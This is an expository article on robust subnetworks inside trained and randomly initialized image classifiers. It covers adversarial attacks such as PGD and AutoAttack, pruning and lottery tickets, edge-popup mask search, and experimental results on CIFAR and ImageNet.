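# Robust subnetworks inside standardly trained and randomly initialized neural networks

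## What is a robust subnetwork, and why would finding one matter?

A robust subnetwork is a part of a neural network that still classifies correctly when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs, even though the full network, called the parent, does not. Researchers obtain one by deleting some of the parent's connections and leaving the rest unchanged. The parent may have had ordinary training or none at all. Work on robust subnetworks combines two older lines of research, on fooling image classifiers and on shrinking them.

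*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of a robust subnetwork inside a network that is not robust. The network was VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It classified 95.0% of unaltered test images correctly, but none once an attacker could adjust the pixels. A subnetwork that kept half the connections, with their weights unchanged, classified 43.5% of attacked images correctly, compared with 51.9% for a VGG-16 trained specifically to withstand attack. Removing parts of a system does not usually give it an ability it lacked, so the subnetwork's robustness needs explaining.

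Finding a robust subnetwork could be useful in practice because the usual defence, adversarial training, is slow. It attacks the network throughout training, which takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training by an estimate quoted in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021). It also needs considerably larger networks, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Fu and colleagues looked for robust subnetworks inside untrained networks and conclude that adversarial training of the weights is "not indispensable". The saving in computation is smaller than that suggests, because their search for the right connections also runs an attack at every step. The theoretical interest seems more durable. If an ordinary network already contains a robust subnetwork, its fragility comes from how its parts combine.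 If the choice of connections creates the robustness, the result shows how much one can do by choosing connections, but little about ordinary networks.

### Attacks and how researchers measure robustness

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The weights, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers on the connections, and there are often millions of them. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores for an image $x$ fit its label $y$. Standard training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss on unaltered examples only.

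An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an image, chosen to make the classifier wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an image $z$ as adversarial for a correctly classified image $x$ if $z$ is a valid image, its distance from $x$ is at most the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, and the classifier puts it in a different class. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 8.

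Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, with a specified limit on how much the image can change. An attack can miss adversarial versions of an image that do exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, trained a network against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. The network's robust accuracy was 89% under that attack but 0.4% under a stronger, 20-step attack.

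The stronger attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at or near the original image, takes many small steps that each raise the loss, and after every step pulls the image back inside the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the pulling back. PGD can fail too. Croce and Hein trace its failures to the fixed step size and to the loss: when a classifier's scores lie very far apart, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

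Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and use different losses, an older gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

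Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation that does the most harm. In practice, PGD approximates this step. The outer minimum represents training, which uses ordinary gradient descent to look for weights that keep that harm small. Their own CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. By comparison, 43.5% is high for a network whose weights were not trained against attacks.

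### Pruning and masks

Pruning means removing connections from a network, normally to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Researchers commonly train the network, remove the weights closest to zero, and then train the remaining weights a little more (fine-tuning). Frankle and Carbin (2018) note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that such methods can remove over 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy.

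A mask $m$ is a list with a one for each weight that stays and a zero for each weight that is removed. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask gives the subnetwork's weights, $\theta \odot m$. The share kept is the number of ones divided by the total number of weights $N$. Papers often quote the pruning rate instead; a pruning rate of 90% is a share kept of 10%. There are $2^N$ possible masks, which is more than $10^{300}$ for a network of just 1,000 weights.

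One can now say exactly what a search for a robust subnetwork looks for. It takes the adversarial training problem and changes what the minimum ranges over:

$$\min_{m\,:\,\|m\|_0 \le k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta \odot m, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask and $k$ is the number of weights it may keep. The weights $\theta$ never move. Only the mask does, and so the procedure goes by the name of mask search.

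A subnetwork's robustness depends greatly on which connections are removed, so pruning without regard to attacks is no substitute for searching for a robust subnetwork. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed pruning experiments and found that some reported gains in robustness and others reported losses. The studies that reported gains from pruning alone had not tested against PGD, and in one study that did, neither the pruned networks nor the originals withstood it.

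### Lottery tickets, trained and untrained

Much of this literature borrows its vocabulary from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns training rather than attacks. They train a network from random weights $\theta_0$, prune the smallest trained weights, and reset the rest to their values in $\theta_0$. They hypothesize that some subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$, where the binary mask $m$ keeps only a small fraction of the weights, can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. In a small network for handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. When the same connections were given new random starting values, the subnetwork learned more slowly than the full network. A winning ticket in their sense is a pattern of connections together with favorable starting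 values, and it still has to be trained.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, proposed the stronger idea that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that is smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matches its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Such a subnetwork is called a strong lottery ticket. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, call Frankle and Carbin's kind "weak". They consider the existence of strong tickets settled by a series of theorems and see finding them as the remaining difficulty. Fu and colleagues gave the name "robust scratch ticket" to a strong ticket that also resists adversarial perturbation.

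The term "robust ticket" can be confusing because many papers that use it train the surviving weights adversarially after pruning. These papers test whether a sparse network can learn to be robust. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) raised doubts that it could when trained from a winning ticket's initial weights. Li and colleagues attributed that failure to the small networks in the experiment and succeeded with VGG-16. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) pruned 80% of a ResNet-18 and trained the rest to 48.2% robust accuracy, compared with 49.4% for the full network. The pruning method in *S2AP* (2025) also adjusts the surviving weights after fixing the mask.

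None of this shows how robust a subnetwork was before its weights changed. Li and colleagues, for example, cut tickets from parents trained only against FGSM, the kind of network that scored 0.4% under PGD. After adversarial training, the tickets reached up to 45.7%, slightly above the full network's 44.8%, but the weights could have acquired some or all of that robustness during this training. The robustness of the 43.5% subnetwork can't have come from later changes to its weights, because Sehwag and colleagues left out the fine-tuning that they use elsewhere in the same paper.

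### Robust and non-robust features

To ask whether an ordinary network has something robust in it, one needs a definition of the something. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supply one. They consider two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. How furry an image looks could be a feature, and so could some faint texture that no person would notice. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label on unaltered data, that is, if for some $\rho > 0$

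$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is *robustly useful*, or simply robust, if for some $\gamma > 0$ the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls the left-hand side of this inequality the feature's robust usefulness. A *useful, non-robust* feature has a usefulness clearly above zero and a robust usefulness below zero. It predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label.

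For example, let $f$ be a weighted sum of pixel values with weights $w$. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$ moves every pixel in the harmful direction, which lowers $y \cdot f$ by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each has a weight of magnitude 0.01, an attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lowers $y \cdot f$ by about 0.96. The usefulness of a good feature then drops from 0.5 to about −0.46. An attacker can easily forge evidence spread thinly over many pixels, because many changes too small to notice add up.

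In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the sign of the total. Standard training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because the loss on clean data depends only on how useful they are. Adversarial training does, because the inner attack makes it harmful to rely on any non-robust feature. On this view, an ordinary network is fragile because it relies on features that are useful on clean inputs but stop being useful when an attacker perturbs those inputs.

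This view has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats "adversarial bugs" as a separate category: perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one model's weights and use no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that such adversarial examples exist.

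Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the image, whether or not a network computes it. Researchers usually treat the units in the last layer before the output as a network's features, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) does. But deleting connections in earlier layers changes what those units compute, so a subnetwork's features may differ from its parent's, and finding a robust feature in one does not prove that the other has one. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that their definition would classify a mixture of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one as non-robust. They argue that such mixtures cannot explain their own experimental results, but deleting connections might separate the features in a mixture.

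### Three accounts of an ordinary network

The *absence account* holds that a standardly trained network with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy has no robust features, and that no subset of its connections computes any. If so, a subnetwork looks robust only because the attack on it failed, and a stronger attack should reduce the 43.5% robust accuracy to nearly zero.

According to the *outweighing account*, a network can contain robust features and still fail under attack, because its classification depends on the total evidence from all its features. Suppose that on some image the robust features contribute +0.4 towards the correct class and the fragile ones +1.0. An attack might reduce the robust contribution to +0.3 and change the fragile one to −0.8, making the total −0.5 and the classification wrong. If this happened on every image, robust accuracy would be 0% even in a network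 full of robust features. Deleting the connections that carry the fragile evidence would leave a total of +0.3 under attack, and the classification would be correct. Clean accuracy may fall a little, since the fragile evidence helped classify unattacked images. If this account is right, the robust features existed before the search for a subnetwork, and it should be possible to find them at work in the parent network.

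On the *raw-material account*, the parent computes few or no robust features, but its millions of weights can be combined into many different functions. The mask search, guided by labels and attacked images, assembles robust ones. The parent's training would then matter little, and a network of random weights should work as well, or nearly as well. The outweighing and raw-material accounts can both be partly true of the same network, since a search might keep some robust features the parent already had and assemble the rest. The dispute would then be over how many of the features were kept and how many were assembled.

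## How can a subnetwork be trained for robustness while its weights stay fixed?

Gradient descent adjusts quantities in small steps, but a mask entry can only be zero or one. Researchers therefore give each weight an adjustable score and keep the weights with the highest scores. Training changes the scores but not the weights. Sehwag and colleagues used this method to search trained parent networks, and Fu and colleagues used it to search random ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, applied it to random parents whose weights are all +1 or −1.

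Write $M_k(s)$ for the mask that keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores $s$. Over $n$ training images, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{s \in \mathbb{R}^N}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(\theta \odot M_k(s),\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i\big).$$

This is the mask problem from the previous section with a change of variable. The minimization is now over $N$ real numbers, one per weight, and the subnetwork's size limit holds automatically because $M_k$ keeps exactly $k$ weights.

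The formula does not depend on how the parent's weights were obtained. Sehwag and colleagues point out that one can train the parent with one loss and search for the mask with another. They obtained their 43.5% subnetwork by training the parent only on clean images and then using attacked images to choose the mask. A random parent is not trained, so only the mask search uses a loss.

The search again uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the loss being minimized may be lower than the true maximum. Sehwag and colleagues also ran searches with losses that compute a provable upper bound on the harm any allowed perturbation could do, which may exceed the true maximum. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

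### Edge-popup with an attack inside it

The score method, called edge-popup, comes from Ramanujan and colleagues, who used it to find their strong lottery tickets without any attacks. An earlier method by Zhou and colleagues learned a probability for each weight and drew a new random mask at every step. It reached 65.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the randomness limited its performance, because in a large network it would almost never draw the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradients unstable. In edge-popup, the current scores alone determine the mask.

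With an attack added, one iteration on a batch of images goes as follows.

1. Rank the scores in each layer by absolute value.
2. Keep the weights at the top of each layer's ranking and set the others to zero.
3. Attack this masked network with PGD, starting from the images in the batch.
4. Compute the masked network's loss on the attacked images.
5. Pass the gradient of that loss back to every score, including the scores of weights that step 2 removed.
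6. Move each score a small step against its gradient, then take the next batch.

Without step 3 this is the original edge-popup.

Step 5 is the difficult one. Take a connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$, with weight $w_{uv}$ and score $s_{uv}$, and let $Z_u$ be the output of $u$. The total input to $v$ is

$$I_v = \sum_u h(s_{uv})\, w_{uv} Z_u,$$

where $h$ equals one if the score makes the cut and zero if it does not. A tiny change in a score almost never alters the ranking, so it leaves the loss exactly where it was, and the true gradient is zero. Gradient descent would stand still. Edge-popup therefore uses a *straight-through* gradient: on the way forward it applies $h$ as defined, and on the way back it pretends that $h(s)$ is simply $s$. The update becomes

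$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u,$$

with step size $\eta$. The product $w_{uv}Z_u$ is what the connection adds to the input of $v$, or would add if it were present. A score rises when that contribution pushes the input in the direction that lowers the loss. Since $h$ has dropped out of the formula, a removed connection keeps receiving updates, and it can "pop up" into the subnetwork again.

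The approximation affects only the scores. The mask is constant during the attack, so PGD follows the exact gradient of the masked network with respect to the pixels, as Liu and colleagues note.

### One update by hand

Suppose three connections lead into a unit and the mask can keep only two of them. The step size is 0.1, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's input is −1, so a larger input would lower the loss.

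| Connection | Weight | Input | Contribution | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Third | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

At first the mask keeps the first two connections, so the unit receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each score then changes by 0.1 times the connection's contribution. The third connection's score rises above the second's, so the mask now keeps the first and third connections, and the unit's input rises to 1 + 2 = 3 without any change to the weights.

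The attack influences the mask because the inputs in this calculation come from an attacked image. Suppose the third connection carries a signal of 2 on the clean image, but the attack cuts it to 0.2. With everything else as before, its score would rise only to 0.12, and the second connection would stay in the subnetwork. A search on clean images would have included the third connection.

Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap like the one in the table lowers the loss on the current batch, provided the loss is smooth enough. If one connection overtakes another, its score must have risen relative to the other's. By the update rule, this means that the swap moves the unit's input in a direction that lowers the loss. The proof ignores second-order terms, so it needs the input to move only slightly. In the example it moved by 2.5, and the gradient at the old input may be a poor guide to the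 loss at the new one. The theorem covers the attacked images already in the batch, but the new subnetwork may be vulnerable to other perturbations, so every iteration has to generate new attacks.

### Starting scores

A basic version of this procedure can give poor results. Much of the success reported in the literature depends on seemingly minor settings, the first of which is the initial values of the scores.

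Ramanujan and colleagues began with random scores. Sehwag and colleagues found that this worked badly when only a few per cent of a trained network's weights were to remain, and they set the starting scores in proportion to the trained weights instead. For a weight $\theta_j$ in layer $i$,

$$s_j^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}}\cdot\frac{\theta_j}{\max|\theta_i|},$$

where the fan-in is the number of inputs each unit in the layer receives and the maximum is over the layer. Because the ranking goes by absolute value, the first mask is the one that ordinary pruning would produce, with the smallest weights removed. The search then departs from it. In the finished masks Sehwag and colleagues saw that some large weights had gone while smaller ones stayed.

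They compared different starting scores on an adversarially trained VGG-16, with fine-tuning after the search. When 10% of the weights were kept, their starting scores led to 49.5% robust accuracy, while four kinds of random starting scores led to about 45%. Plain magnitude pruning reached 47.7%, so searching from random scores was worse than not searching at all. When only 1% of the weights were kept, robust accuracy was 41.7% with their starting scores, under 37% with random ones and 34.1% with magnitude pruning. They attribute the advantage of their starting scores to larger gradients throughout the search.

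Fine-tuning makes this comparison less clear because it changes the weights, so a second test stopped after the mask search, with 1% of the weights kept. Robust accuracy was 35.8% with the square-root factor in the formula and 31.6% without it. Changing the constant from 6 to 4 or 10 mattered less than removing the factor, and robust accuracy was 35.7% with either value.

*Ex uno plures* (2021), which splits one trained network into an ensemble of subnetworks, also starts edge-popup from the trained weights. A random parent's weights contain no information about the task, and if they all have the same magnitude, as in the networks described next, the formula would give every score in a layer the same rank. Searches in random parents therefore start from random scores.

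### Which random weights to search

The search can't adjust the weights, so their initial values matter. A common way to initialize a network, Kaiming Normal, draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit. This keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. Ramanujan and colleagues got better results with their Signed Kaiming Constant, which gives every weight in a layer the same magnitude, $\sqrt{2/n}$, and a random sign.

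On ImageNet, with 30% of the weights kept, switching from normally distributed weights to weights of constant magnitude raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 68.6% in a ResNet-50 and from 68.0% to 73.3% in a Wide ResNet-50. One plausible reason is that a normal distribution puts many weights near zero, where keeping or removing them makes little difference. Removing weights also weakens the signal, so Ramanujan and colleagues tried enlarging the surviving weights by dividing them by the square root of the share kept. This helped considerably on ImageNet but made no visible difference on CIFAR-10.

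Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with attacks included in training, using four initializations of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All four contained robust subnetworks, and the Signed Kaiming Constant gave the most robust ones at every share of weights kept. This ranking may not hold for every task. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) found that edge-popup did better with uniformly distributed weights on two toy problems. In Ramanujan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a uniform distribution had performed much worse than the signed constant.

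Liu and colleagues set every weight to +1 or −1. They argue that the magnitude shared by a layer's weights does not affect the prediction. Most layers in a modern network are followed by batch normalization, which rescales its inputs to a standard mean and variance and so cancels any common factor. In layers without it, a common factor multiplies all the class scores equally, so the highest score stays the highest.

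### The last normalization layer

However, a common factor does change the loss that guides the search. Going from the signed constant to ±1 enlarges the network's class scores, which saturates the function that turns them into probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that the gradient then nearly vanishes for correctly classified images and can become very large for misclassified ones. Croce and Hein found that large gaps between class scores can also keep PGD from finding adversarial examples, so the attack used in the search may weaken too.

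Their remedy is to add a batch normalization layer at the end of the network, just before the probabilities. They tested it on a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the weights kept, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack and perturbations limited to 8/255. Without the extra layer, robust accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 41.0%, depending on how widely the starting scores were spread. With it, the range was 44.4% to 45.1%. The layer raised accuracy and removed the need to tune the spread.

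The signed constant also gained, from 39.6% to 45.0%, practically matching the best result for ±1 weights. But the gain depends on how the search distributes the surviving weights over the layers. When every layer kept the same share, the extra layer added only 0.6 points for ±1 weights, bringing them to 30.6%, well below the signed constant's 39.3%.

Batch normalization also means that the mask is not strictly the only thing learned. In the networks of Ramanujan and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, these layers have no trainable parameters, but they estimate the mean and variance of their inputs from the training data. These estimates could account for a small part of a subnetwork's accuracy. Christopherson and colleagues left batch normalization out of a convolutional network for this reason. Edge-popup still found subnetworks with about 46% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above the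 10% of random guessing, using only 5,000 training images.

### Sharing the budget among layers

Ramanujan and colleagues, Sehwag and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all keep the same share of weights in every layer. The alternative is to rank the scores of all weights in the network together and keep the highest. But scores differ in size from layer to layer, and when the share kept is low, such as 1%, this can remove a whole layer and disconnect the layers before it from those after it.

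Keeping the same percentage of weights in every layer leaves small layers with very few. The first layer of a ResNet-34 has 1,728 weights, so keeping 1% leaves 17. Swapping a single connection can then change the whole network's output, which makes the search unstable. Keeping an equal number of weights in every layer instead leaves small layers unpruned. There is then nothing to search for in those layers, and their random weights add noise to everything that passes through.

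Liu and colleagues interpolate between these policies. If layer $i$ has $n_i$ weights, the number it keeps is

$$m_i = c\, n_i^{\,p}, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1,$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every layer and makes the $m_i$ add up to the total budget. At $p=1$ every layer keeps the same share, and at $p=0$ the same number. Each extreme has something to recommend it. They prove that equal shares approximately maximize the number of possible masks, and that equal numbers maximize an upper bound on the number of paths from input to output.

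Suppose a two-layer network with 1,728 and 589,824 weights keeps 1% of the total, or 5,916. Keeping the same fraction of each layer leaves the smaller one with 17 weights. With $p=0.5$, it keeps 304. With $p=0$, its share would be 2,958, which is more than it has, so it keeps all 1,728.

The effect on robust accuracy is dramatic. These are some of Liu and colleagues' AutoAttack results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with ±1 weights and the last normalization layer in place:

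| | 50% of weights kept | 10% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.1$ | 4.4 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| $p=0.5$ | 9.2 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| $p=1$ (equal shares) | 42.9 | 42.1 | 34.6 |

When 50% of the weights are kept, changing only $p$ can make the difference between a subnetwork that is nearly useless under attack and one of the better ones in the table. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a parent contains no robust subnetwork, because another division of the same budget might have found one. Comparing subnetworks of different sizes at a single value of $p$ can also mislead. With equal shares, robustness seems to drop when the subnetwork shrinks to 1%, but with $p=0.1$ the smallest subnetwork is the best of the three.

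### What the search costs, and what it sees

Fu and colleagues ran their CIFAR searches for 160 epochs (passes through the training images) with 7-step PGD. Each PGD step takes a forward and backward pass through the network, and updating the scores takes one more, so the search takes about as much computation as 160 × 8 = 1,280 epochs of standard training. Liu and colleagues used 400 epochs and 10 steps, equivalent to 4,400 standard epochs. Sehwag and colleagues used only 20 epochs and 10 steps, equivalent to 220, but they started from a parent network already trained for 100 epochs. Their adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also used 500,000 extra images with machine-assigned labels, so their epochs may not be comparable with the others.

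A sparse mask does little to shorten the search, because the straight-through gradient is computed for all $N$ scores whether the mask keeps half the weights or 1%. Training with a weaker attack takes less computation. For ImageNet, Fu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a single-step attack from a random starting point. Liu and colleagues tried single-step attacks that reuse each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. With these attacks, robust accuracy fell from 45.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-10 but barely changed on CIFAR-100, from 34.8% to 34.5%.

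These drawbacks arise because the search uses millions of adversarial examples and their correct labels. It differs from adversarial training in that the gradients update a score for each weight instead of the weight itself. Fu and colleagues describe their subnetworks as having "inborn robustness", and although the weights are never trained, the mask is learned from the same kind of data as an adversarially trained network.

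The amount and quality of these data affect the outcome. Fu and colleagues found that searches with 7-step PGD gave more robust subnetworks than searches with either of two single-step attacks. Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of training images used in the search, keeping 1% of a VGG-16's weights and fine-tuning afterwards. Searching with only a handful of images hardly improved on magnitude pruning. The benefit appeared at around 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and grew with more images. Search time mattered less, since five epochs gave most of the gain.

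### Extraction methods from 2026

Two recent papers try to fix weaknesses in edge-popup, one in how it divides the pruning budget among layers and the other in its gradient. Both papers concern clean accuracy.

For Christopherson and colleagues, the main obstacle is deciding how many weights each layer should keep. Even a toy network with three layers and 950 weights allows over 18 million choices. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on the choice. Their method, double-scoring, gives each layer a second set of scores, dummies that belong to no weight. The search ranks both sets together and keeps the top half. The more dummies the top half contains, the fewer real weights the layer keeps, so the ranking determines each layer's share. Any mask remains possible, because a layer can keep $j$ of its $d$ weights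 by having $d-j$ dummies in the top half.

With a target of 10% of the weights, double-scoring reached 82.7% and edge-popup 77.7%, but double-scoring kept 18.7% of the weights. On CIFAR-10, when edge-popup kept as many weights as double-scoring, the two performed about equally, at 46.2% and 46.7%. At a smaller size, edge-popup was slightly ahead. The advantage of double-scoring is that it doesn't require finding a good budget by trial and error.

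Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, do away with the straight-through gradient. They multiply each weight by a gate

$$z = \max\big(0, \min(1, \mu + \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is learned and $\epsilon$ here is random noise drawn anew at each step, not the perturbation limit. A gate can take values between zero and one, so the loss has a genuine gradient with respect to $\mu$. A penalty on the expected number of open gates, whose strength the user sets, replaces the fixed budget. After training they switch off the noise and keep exactly the weights with $\mu > 0$. In a random Wide ResNet-50 they found a subnetwork with 9.5% of the weights and 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They credit edge-popup with the same accuracy at a share kept of 50%, but give no figure for it at 9.5%, so the comparison does not show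 how much of the difference is due to the gradient.

The experiments that establish these two methods use no adversarial loss and no attack. Tsayag and Lindenbaum use "robustness" to mean that the method still works when the parent network is smaller. Double-scoring would be easy to adapt, since it changes only the ranking and PGD can be used in the usual place. It is an attractive candidate because the division of the budget mattered so much in Liu and colleagues' searches. The gates would be harder to adapt. Their noise makes the network slightly different at every step, so PGD would have to attack the same random draw that the loss then uses. The final rounding to zero or one would also produce a network that had not been attacked during the search.

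## What has been found inside networks that were never trained?

Fu and colleagues searched four randomly initialized image classifiers from the ResNet family: a ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet. The number in each name is the network's number of layers. Each subnetwork kept the same share of weights in every layer. On CIFAR, they attacked the subnetworks with 20-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and averaged the results over three random seeds. For comparison, they trained the full CIFAR networks adversarially.

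A random network with all its connections does little better than guessing. The subnetwork that kept 20% of the random ResNet-18 correctly classified about 79% of clean CIFAR-10 images and about 48% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the full ResNet-18 reached 81.7% and 50.2%, which is 2.4 and 2.1 points higher. The choice of mask must account for nearly all of the subnetwork's performance. Christopherson and colleagues found that a randomly chosen mask leaves a random network at chance level, with about 9% accuracy on the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST.

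The larger parent network gave better subnetworks. Fu and colleagues found a subnetwork with 10% of a randomly initialized WideResNet-32's weights that reached 51.4% robust accuracy without any weight training. They compare it with a lottery ticket that Li and colleagues had cut from the same architecture, which kept 20% of the weights and reached 50.5% after those weights were trained adversarially.

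### Equal size is not an equal comparison

Some of the most striking results in the paper compare a subnetwork of a large random network with a small trained network that has about as many weights. On ImageNet, the results were as follows, with accuracies in per cent:

| | Weights (millions) | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 11.2 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 50.4 | 25.5 |
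| Subnetwork of random ResNet-50, 40% kept | 9.4 | 53.8 | 35.2 | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Subnetwork of random ResNet-101, 25% kept | 10.6 | 60.6 | 40.7 | 54.8 | 26.7 |

The ResNet-101 subnetwork beat the trained ResNet-18 by 3.6 points of robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation limit and by 1.2 points at the larger one. But the number of surviving weights doesn't reflect two advantages the subnetwork gets from the full network. It still passes each image through 101 layers, and deeper networks usually classify better regardless of how they are trained. The search could also adjust a score for each of the random ResNet-101's roughly 42 million weights, whereas adversarial training of the ResNet-18 could adjust only 11 million parameters. The subnetwork of a ResNet-50, which has 24 million weights, only about twice as many as the ResNet-18, had lower robust accuracy than the trained ResNet-18 at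 both limits.

The ImageNet comparison would be fairer if it included a ResNet-101 that had been adversarially trained and then pruned to the same size. The CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of baseline matters. The subnetwork with 10% of the random WideResNet-32's weights was 1.1 points more robust than an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with 60% fewer weights. But it was about one point less robust than the full WideResNet-32 after adversarial training, which reached 52.3%.

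Comparing the number of weights, however, understates how much storage the subnetwork saves. A computer can regenerate the random weights from a short seed, so only the mask needs to be stored, at one bit per weight of the parent. The mask for the ResNet-101 takes about 5 megabytes, whereas the ResNet-18's trained weights take about 45 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each.

### Conditions that change the result

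On CIFAR, subnetworks with about 5% to 40% of the weights came close to the adversarially trained full network. Fu and colleagues say performance declines outside this range because very small subnetworks have too few weights, while those that keep more than about 60% resemble the random parent. The decline at the upper end is gradual, though. A ResNet-18 subnetwork with 70% of the weights still had 42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and larger subnetworks become as unable to classify as the random parent only when they keep nearly all its connections.

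Fu and colleagues compared four initializations, which ranked in the same order for clean accuracy as for robust accuracy. The Signed Kaiming Constant ranked first on both, so it seems to be a better initialization for classifiers in general, with no special connection to robustness.

Searching with a weaker attack reduces robustness somewhat, but even searches with the single-step attack FGSM found subnetworks that withstood 20-step PGD. This is somewhat surprising, because training a network's weights against FGSM can leave it with almost no robustness to PGD. The loss varies with the parent network. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10-step PGD with their single-step method, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4 points in the ResNet-34, 5 in a ResNet-50 and 9 in a ResNet-18. But the ResNet-34's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.6% to 81.6%.

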